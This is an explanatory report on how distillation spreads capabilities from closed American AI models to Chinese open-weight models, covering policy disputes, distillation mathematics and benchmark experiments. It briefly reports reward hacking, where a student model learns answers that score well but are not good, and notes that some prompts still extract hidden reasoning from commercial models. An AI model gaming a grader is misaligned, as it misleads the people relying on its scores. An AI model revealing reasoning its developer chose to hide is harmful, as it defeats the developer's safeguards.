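# Open-weight and closed frontier models in U.S.–China competition: how distilled capabilities spread and how governments respond

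## What open-weight, closed and distilled models are, and the question they raise

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a business partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. The leading American models of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, are closed. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. U.S. agencies allege that these companies trained their models partly on text produced by American models, a technique called distillation. The dispute over distillation began among software companies and now involves the U.S. and Chinese governments.

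A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes one token at a time, each about three quarters of an English word. It calculates each token from all the text so far, using numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well and can carry out tasks. They are what a developer gets for its spending on chips, data and engineers, and they fit in a file. When Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the file held 2.8 trillion weights and took up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). An external hard drive can hold it, though running the model takes a cluster of data-center chips.

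Anyone who has the file can also change the model by training it further on their own examples. Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, calls a model fully open-source only if its developer also releases the code and training data; most of the "open" models in the paper come with only the weights. Open-weight models may have license conditions. Moonshot's license for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated American companies' use of these models in 2026.

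Users of a closed model never receive its weights. They type into the developer's app or connect their own software through an API, which lets programs send requests to a hosted model, and pay by the token. Every request therefore passes through the host's servers. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), sorts what the host can observe into four kinds of signal: what the user asks for, who owns the account, where the traffic comes from, and how the account behaves over time. But the host isn't always the developer. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends the request to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models.

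A model can go from closed to open without changing. Moonshot launched K3, one of China's most capable models, as a hosted service on July 16 and kept it closed for eleven days. It put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, on July 27, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

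The developer of a closed model can ban a customer, withdraw a faulty version, or add a filter to block a new kind of misuse. None of these measures works on a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese open-weight models with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later budgeted $5 billion to remove. It considers the models harder to deal with because a radio stays on its tower, while a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committee wrote to warn American businesses off Chinese models, and the comparison suits that purpose, but copies of an American open-weight model would be just as hard to trace.

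The developer also cannot see how people use its model, and often earns nothing from its users. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Both Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Because companies can use these models without paying the developers, spending is a poor guide to how widely companies use Chinese models. Running Qwen in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending Airbnb guests' data to China, as the congressional committees acknowledge.

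In return, other people adapt the developer's model, find its faults and build tools around it. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption speeds up improvement and improvement brings more adoption. By March 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models that others had made by modifying Qwen. Publishing the weights can also ease a shortage of computing capacity, because any company with enough chips can then serve the model to customers. That matters when U.S. export controls limit a developer's access to advanced chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of K3's launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

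The big American laboratories have more computing power and weigh the decision to release weights differently. According to Luong, their advantage rests on training know-how, infrastructure and the composition of their data as well as on size, and keeping the weights private helps protect those secrets.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and uses its responses to train another model, the student. The teacher's weights stay on its owner's servers, so protecting them from theft doesn't prevent distillation. The developer can target particular skills, such as writing software, by choosing the prompts.

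Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it widely used and legitimate, and notes that laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek did this with R1. OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used it in developing its open model Olmo 3.

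The objection is to unauthorized distillation, which breaks the teacher model's terms of use or access rules. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, for example, so a Beijing laboratory that uses Claude through accounts under false names breaks Anthropic's rules before it trains anything. Anthropic calls unauthorized distillation a "distillation attack". U.S. officials prefer "adversarial distillation", which can mean more than a breach of contract. CNAS defines it as extraction at scale, through unauthorized access, for the benefit of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. A startup in California could therefore do exactly what Moonshot allegedly did without meeting that definition.

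A developer can download an open-weight model and distill it without an account, and the model's owner will not see it happen. CNAS expects gains to spread this way inside China, with one company extracting a capability from an American model and its domestic rivals then distilling freely from that company's model. American open-weight models can be distilled too. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the U.S. agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, lists GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, among the models that Moonshot used.

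### Two gaps

Public debate tends to conflate how far open-weight models trail closed ones with how far China trails the United States. Headlines such as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* encourage this. The confusion is understandable because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a release like K3 can narrow both gaps at once.

Still, both countries produce open-weight and closed models. In the United States, Meta released the weights of its Llama models, with some restrictions; Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family; and Thinking Machines, a startup founded by a former OpenAI executive, made its debut in July 2026 with an open-weight model. Over six months in 2026, Hugging Face recorded 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's, compared with more than 3 billion of Qwen, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen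 overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. But the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops Qwen, offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a hosted service.

Measurements of the two gaps differ. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the closed frontier, according to its *Open-weight models* page. A month earlier the U.S. government's AI testing center, CAISI, had judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The figures are compatible because Epoch AI tracked the best open-weight models of any nationality, while CAISI assessed a single Chinese model.

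The gaps can also change independently. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing weights, the best open-weight models would fall further behind the closed ones with every new release, but the position of China's own laboratories would not change. Observers have predicted such an order ever since DeepSeek's R1 came out. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't made up its mind, since Xi Jinping, China's leader, called in a July 2026 speech for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, open-weight models would immediately catch up with OpenAI's closed frontier, and Chinese laboratories could download the model too.

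### How the dispute developed

- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to the American frontier despite U.S. export controls on advanced chips.
- February 2026: Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- April 2026: Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, signed NSTM-4, a memorandum on the distillation of American models by foreign entities based mainly in China, as described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.
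- July 2026: Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, and published its weights eleven days later.
- September 2026: The NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their development strategy.
- November 2026: Two House committees released the report announced in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

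All but two of these events are American accusations or policy documents, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. China's embassy in Washington has denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights" (quoted in TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*). Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see NSTM-4 as a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

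### What would settle the argument

R1 shows why the two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same model. Luong took it as a sign that Chinese laboratories could approach the frontier despite the chip controls, and she credits the chip shortage with pushing them to experiment. Anthropic thinks rapid Chinese advances of this kind depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that observers are wrong to see them as evidence that the controls have failed. Both accounts would predict a strong, cheap Chinese model, so the arrival of another one can't show which is right, but the answers to three narrower questions might.

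The cleanest way to test whether access to the outputs of American frontier models shortens China's lag would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without those outputs, and compare the results. According to CNAS, no outsider has done this because analysts lack the base model, the developer's own data and the distilled data, and because the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Analysts therefore have to rely on smaller experiments and indirect signs. One sign is that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce this pattern, since skills in science and programming may be easier to extract. But CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if a laboratory simply put its limited resources into commercially useful skills.

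If distillation produces a gain, does publishing the model's weights spread it? The gain could stay largely with the company that did the distilling, or reach rival laboratories, ordinary businesses and attackers. Download counts are weak evidence of spread, because an engineer may try a model once and delete it, while a single copy on a company's servers can handle thousands of customers a day. Better evidence would be other developers' models improving soon after a release in the skills the published model was good at, or companies showing what they had built on it.

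The remaining question is whether countermeasures do more harm than good. They are useful only if they preserve some of the American lead, and they won't if Chinese laboratories gain little from American outputs or find another way to get them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House plan would frighten those laboratories much. Stricter identity checks burden honest customers as well as distillers. Restrictions on Chinese models could protect American companies at home but lose them users abroad, and businesses that already rely on those models would have to remove them. DoorDash estimates that replacing one of its Chinese models, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

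## How a model learns from another model's outputs

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Engineers could often improve a system by training several models on the same data and averaging their predictions, but running them all for every user was slow and expensive. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and trained one small model to imitate the whole group. People who distill commercial models today use the same idea but have much less information, because they see the text the model produces but not the probabilities used to choose each word.

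### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The models in the 2015 paper sorted images and sounds into categories. They computed a score, or logit, for every category and converted the scores into probabilities. An ordinary training label identifies only the correct category, such as "BMW" for a photograph of one. A trained teacher model also gives a probability for each wrong category. For the same photograph, a good teacher gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one many times higher than it gives "carrot". A student model that reproduces these relative probabilities learns which things resemble each other.

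On easy tasks the useful ratios lie between numbers too small to affect training. A teacher might give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for category $i$ and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. A temperature of 1 gives the model's normal probabilities, and a higher temperature evens them out. Suppose a teacher gives "car" 99.9%, "garbage truck" 0.1% and "carrot" one in a million. At a temperature of 5, the same logits give about 76%, 19% and 5%. The order hasn't changed, but the wrong answers now have probabilities large enough for the student to learn from.

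The student's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, combines the teacher's probabilities with the true labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

- CE is the cross-entropy, which for any target $p$ is smallest when the student's probabilities $q$ match it.
- $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at temperature $T$.
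- $y$ is the true label, with 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest. The student's probabilities at normal temperature, $q^{(1)}$, have to match it.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The best results generally came from giving the true labels considerably less weight than the teacher.
- $T^2$ corrects a side effect. Raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's influence on the student's weights by a factor of about $T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ restores it.

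The method worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained normally, but only 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. At first it gave the category "3" too low a score, but after they corrected for that, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network had given to images of other digits.

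### Learning from text alone

Each time a language model generates a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A company that distills its own model can use all of these probabilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that API customers generally receive only text, without access to the probabilities, the training data or the model's design.

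So the customer treats the teacher's text as the right answer. Given $n$ prompts $x^i$, each with an answer of $M$ tokens $a^i_1, \dots, a^i_M$, the student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta\big(a^i_m \mid x^i, a^i_1, \dots, a^i_{m-1}\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and everything the teacher has written so far. This is maximum likelihood, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note: training looks for the weights that make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. Developers use the same loss to train on text by people, so distilling from an API takes no special software.

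Text carries less information per token than probabilities do. If a teacher would continue a sentence with "therefore" 70% of the time and "so" 30%, the full probabilities show this directly. A customer who receives only text sees one word or the other and would need many samples to estimate the split. With enough samples, the average text loss equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's normal probabilities, so the disadvantage of text is that it takes more samples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the word "distillation" inaccurate for training on text, but companies and governments now use it that way.

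### Four uses of a teacher

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text. Post-training then refines it, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. CNAS identifies four ways developers can use another company's model during training.

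The most familiar way for a model to learn from another is to train on material the other model wrote. Developers are running short of fresh internet text, so they ask models to invent tasks and answer them, and use the results in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn ten question-and-answer pairs about facts in Wikipedia into 6,000 more, showing it five pairs at a time and asking for similar but different ones.

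A teacher can also supply reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. These enter at the same two stages as other written material, but they show far more of how the teacher reached its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, reports that the model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without such working, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

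A developer can also use a strong model to clean data from any source, by removing duplicates and junk before pre-training or finding subtle mistakes in worked solutions before supervised fine-tuning. This use is hard to detect from the finished model because the student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote, and so may not pick up the teacher's phrasing.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by grading its answers. For much of mathematics and programming, a developer doesn't need another model to do the grading, because software can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests. DeepSeek used such rule-based checks to train R1's reasoning. No such rule exists for general helpfulness, so the company had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order to cancel any preference for the one that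 came first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with clear winners and used them to train a separate grading model. DeepSeek owned all of these models, but the same procedure works with a rival's model as the judge.

CNAS expects graders to matter more as tasks get harder. Any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a student model has converted a large program into another programming language without losing any features. Graders are also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the student learns to produce answers that score well but aren't good. Because of this risk, DeepSeek used its grading model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

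### What students gain

The best-known public results come from DeepSeek's distillation of R1. The company used R1 to generate 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them without reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that such a distillation needs around 4 billion tokens of text. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The table gives the scores, in percent, that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for R1 and the Qwen2.5 models distilled from it.

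| Model | AIME 2024 (hard competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

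The largest student came within about ten points of its teacher on every test. The student with 1.5 billion weights scored 10 points lower than the one with 32 billion on MATH-500 and 44 points lower on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing among four options would get 25%, the smallest model scored 33.8%. It beat GPT-4o on AIME, by 28.9% to 9.3%, but scored only about half as well as GPT-4o in programming. The mathematics scores alone would therefore overstate how much of a leading model's ability distillation had fitted into a file small enough for a phone.

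A student's performance depends on the model it starts from as well as its size. A Llama student with 70 billion weights scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with 32 billion. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities, and warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

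DeepSeek also tested whether a student model could do as well by trial and error. It trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, and the model reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA. The distilled version of the same model scored 72.6% and 62.1%. For a model of this size, distillation produced better results than large-scale reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek considered it much cheaper.

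A more recent experiment separates the effect of the teacher's reasoning from the effect of its answers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model solved 0.76% of the test problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. Training on reasoning traces brought it to 51.75% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the teacher, 53.57% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.78% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The model may have started below 1% simply because it failed to present its answers properly. But question-and-answer training should fix that, and it added less than three points, so presentation probably explains little of the gain from reasoning traces.

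Gains on MATH, a set of competition problems, were much smaller. Training on questions and answers raised the student's score from 1.01% to 11.25%, and training on traces from the three commercial models raised it only to between 12.09% and 16.33%. The problems may have been too hard for a student this small. The researchers also trained on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, which may have limited the gains because full solutions to competition problems are often longer.

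None of the three commercial teachers was its maker's strongest model. In their main experiments, Allouah and colleagues used a free teacher instead, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. With this teacher, the same Llama student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, roughly the same as with the American services. For problems at this level, having worked solutions mattered far more than which model had written them. That may not hold for a student near the frontier, which has little to learn from a weak model. The experiments also show a skill passing through two rounds of distillation, from R1 to Qwen and from Qwen to Llama.

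### What hiding the traces does

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show users only a short summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, partly to make distillation harder. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much a student model loses without the full reasoning. They used R1 as the teacher because its full traces are public, and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model in three ways on 10,000 problems. JEEBench consists of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions. Scores are in percent.

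| Training material | JEEBench | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 71.2 | 28.9 |
| Answers only | 21.6 | 61.0 | 25.4 |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0 | 63.0 | 25.6 |
| Full traces and answers | 43.7 | 72.2 | 33.2 |

Training on full traces raised the Qwen model's JEEBench score by more than 15 points, while training on answers or summaries made the model worse than before. It was already good at mathematics, and training on short outputs may have taught it to skip steps it used to write out. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, which started from a lower level, improved on MATH-500 from 42.1% to 45.8% with summaries and to 59.6% with full traces. Summarizing therefore removed about four fifths of the gain from full traces.

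Allouah and colleagues found that their student learned less from summaries than from full traces but still improved noticeably. This probably differs from the Qwen case because their student started out weaker, and a model that solves almost nothing can learn from an outline that would only disrupt a better one. A developer with a strong model of its own is closer to the Qwen case, so hiding traces should considerably reduce what it learns. But Zhang and colleagues later recovered much of the lost improvement without seeing the teacher's reasoning, and according to CNAS some prompts still get American models to reveal it. Hiding traces also doesn't stop a customer from using a model to clean data or grade answers.

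### Style without skill

Early student models distilled from ChatGPT sounded more capable than they were. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

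On benchmarks of factual knowledge, programming and general problem-solving, however, the student models did no better than before training and sometimes did worse, and adding more ChatGPT text didn't help. They had learned to write in confident, well-organized paragraphs. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, the best student gave an answer that was laid out just like ChatGPT's but was wrong throughout. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

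In the same study, however, training on the 6,000 synthetic questions about Wikipedia facts brought a student close to ChatGPT on that kind of question, and starting from a larger model improved results across the board. The researchers concluded that open developers would do better to build stronger base models than to imitate commercial ones.

DeepSeek's results two years later fit these findings fairly well, even though they look like a reversal. The R1 students started from much better base models, and their training data concentrated on reasoning. They did best in mathematics, where the traces gave them the most training. The new finding was that one narrow skill, working through a problem step by step, is useful in many fields. Even so, a Chinese model that sounds like Claude hasn't necessarily acquired Claude's abilities.

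### Errors that compound over long tasks

A student model trained on a teacher model's text learns to predict each token only from text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text. One mistake can put it in a situation that never came up in training, where it is more likely to make another.

Robotics researchers studied this problem before language models existed in their present form. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard result. Suppose a student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations its teacher meets. Over a task of $K$ steps, its expected total of mistakes satisfies

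$$J_{\text{student}} \le J_{\text{teacher}} + K^2\varepsilon$$

The loss can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task has both more chances for error and more steps that an error can spoil. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyzes the worst case. The student makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, $K-t+1$ in total. Summing over $t$ gives an expected loss of at most $K^2\varepsilon$, and never more than $K$.

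A student model that made an error once in a thousand steps and never recovered would lose, on average, about 0.05 steps of a 10-step task, 5 steps of a 100-step task and 368 steps of a 1,000-step task. If it always recovered at once, it would lose an average of one step of the 1,000-step task. This matters for the rivalry over AI agents, which take hundreds of actions to write software or operate computers. A distilled model could match its teacher on short exam questions and still fall well behind over a day's work.

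Theorists dispute how much of this applies to language models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst-case growth, with the square of the task's length, for students that learn reasoning from a teacher's text. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the expected loss can grow only in proportion to the task's length if the student uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and can reproduce the teacher exactly. Their guarantee is strongest for a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation. Language models choose tokens partly at random, and with such teachers the loss can again grow with the square of the length.

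The assumption that the student can reproduce its teacher also fails in many real cases. Rohatgi and colleagues studied students too limited to do so, giving the example of a powerful model distilled into a weaker one. Such a student can end up further from the teacher than the best possible model of its kind, by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Changing the loss doesn't remove the problem as long as training works by predicting one token at a time. Small distilled models are therefore most at risk on long tasks, while a large Chinese model close in size to its teacher may largely avoid the problem. Reasoning traces should also help, since R1's contain false starts and corrections that can teach a student to recover from mistakes.

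Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the student acts and the teacher shows what it would have done in the situations the student reaches. If mistakes are recoverable, the loss then grows in proportion to length. The equivalent for language models, on-policy distillation, trains the student on answers it wrote itself. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that this gives better results than a fixed set of teacher outputs but takes longer. It also requires the teacher's feedback on new text throughout training, so a laboratory needs continued access to the teacher, whereas it can reuse or share traces it has already collected without that access.

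### Why the student still needs practice of its own

A student model trained to imitate a teacher's text may beat the teacher on some tests, but the training loss doesn't reward it for finding a better method than the teacher's. Reinforcement learning does, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by raising its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning.

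Because the base model might already have absorbed other models' reasoning from the internet, DeepSeek also tested Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned in the usual way. So a model can develop longer reasoning without copying it, although this one scored far below the 55.5% of the same-sized model trained on R1's outputs.

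Distillation and reinforcement learning work best in sequence, and DeepSeek's training formula shows why. The system writes 16 answers to each question and scores every answer against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, std is the standard deviation, and a positive $A_i$ makes similar answers more likely in future. If all 16 answers are wrong, none of them stands out and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will get at least one right answer in a group of 16 only 1.6% of the time. If imitating a teacher raises its success rate to one in ten, that happens 81% of the time. Small models can also fail at reinforcement learning for another reason. When DeepSeek tried it on two early models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights,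 they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully.

DeepSeek trained its published distilled R1 models only by imitation, and thought that reinforcement learning could improve them substantially. Their scores therefore understate what a laboratory could achieve by using both methods. Epoch AI doubts that imitation alone can produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of tasks, and expects even laboratories with little computing power to need large-scale reinforcement learning. A laboratory still has to build the practice tasks and find the chips to run them, however good the reasoning traces it starts from.

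## How much of a compute shortage distillation can make up

Chips are the scarcest resource for Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Those two companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, which Epoch AI used for the figures below. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports. Research compute is used for experiments and training, and serving compute is used to answer customers' requests.

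| Company | Period | Research compute ($ million) | Serving compute ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 |

If the Chinese companies kept spending at the same rate through December, they spent about $620 million that year, an eleventh of Anthropic's $6.8 billion. The gap in research compute was smaller, about seven to one, because serving customers took up 40% of Anthropic's compute spending and only 5% of Z.ai's.

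The gap has probably grown since. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chinese press reports on MiniMax's and Z.ai's half-year results don't separate compute from other costs, but they give enough detail to set an upper limit. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development and $96 million on providing its services, according to 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. The figures for Z.ai in 凤凰网科技's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) come to about $317 million and $104 million. Much of this money went to salaries, but even if all of it had gone to compute, Anthropic would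 still have spent about eleven times as much as the two companies combined.

China's shortage of computing power shows up in national figures as well as at MiniMax and Z.ai, which are small next to Alibaba or Tencent and may make the country look shorter of chips than it is. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million, based on the electric power its data centers can draw.

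### Inventing, copying and learning from rivals' models

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up only by using that compute better. Epoch AI considers three ways to do that: inventing better methods, copying other people's methods, and training on rivals' outputs. Each can close the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

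DeepSeek has shown that a company short of chips can still invent new methods. It developed a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and the group-scoring formula it used to train R1. A shortage may even encourage riskier experiments, since a failure costs far less on a small training run than on a giant one. But testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions help more at larger scale, including the transformer, the basic design of modern language models. The leading companies can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks companies with more chips may have an advantage in inventing new methods, and notes that the transformer came from Google and the first reasoning models from OpenAI.

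Methods leak as researchers change jobs, gossip and publish. A small academic team took seven months or less to come fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, working from little more than an outline of its design. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months and used perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though the compute figure for o1 is a guess.

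Copying could save a follower a lot of compute, because most research compute goes to finding out what works. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. A company that could skip the experiments would put a much larger share into final runs. MiniMax's spending fits this pattern and Z.ai's doesn't, so Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. Both still spend more on experiments than on final runs.

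Leading labs also copy, and they may do it faster than the labs behind them. They can read DeepSeek's papers and download its weights. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Training on a rival's outputs is the only one of these methods that clearly favors the follower, because only the follower has a rival with a better model to learn from. Leaders do distill their own large models into smaller ones, but they first have to pay to develop the large ones. A follower can use a model that cost billions of dollars to develop as a teacher and pay only for the queries.

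### Why "several-fold" is a weak estimate

Epoch AI tentatively believes that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times as far. Part of the evidence comes from the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Distillation appeared to help as much as a several-fold increase in pre-training compute on a graduate-level science test, and as much as an increase of hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test. This range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the skill, and a laboratory trying to match Claude or GPT needs many skills.

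Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 used about a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was built, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the compute reduction from distillation.

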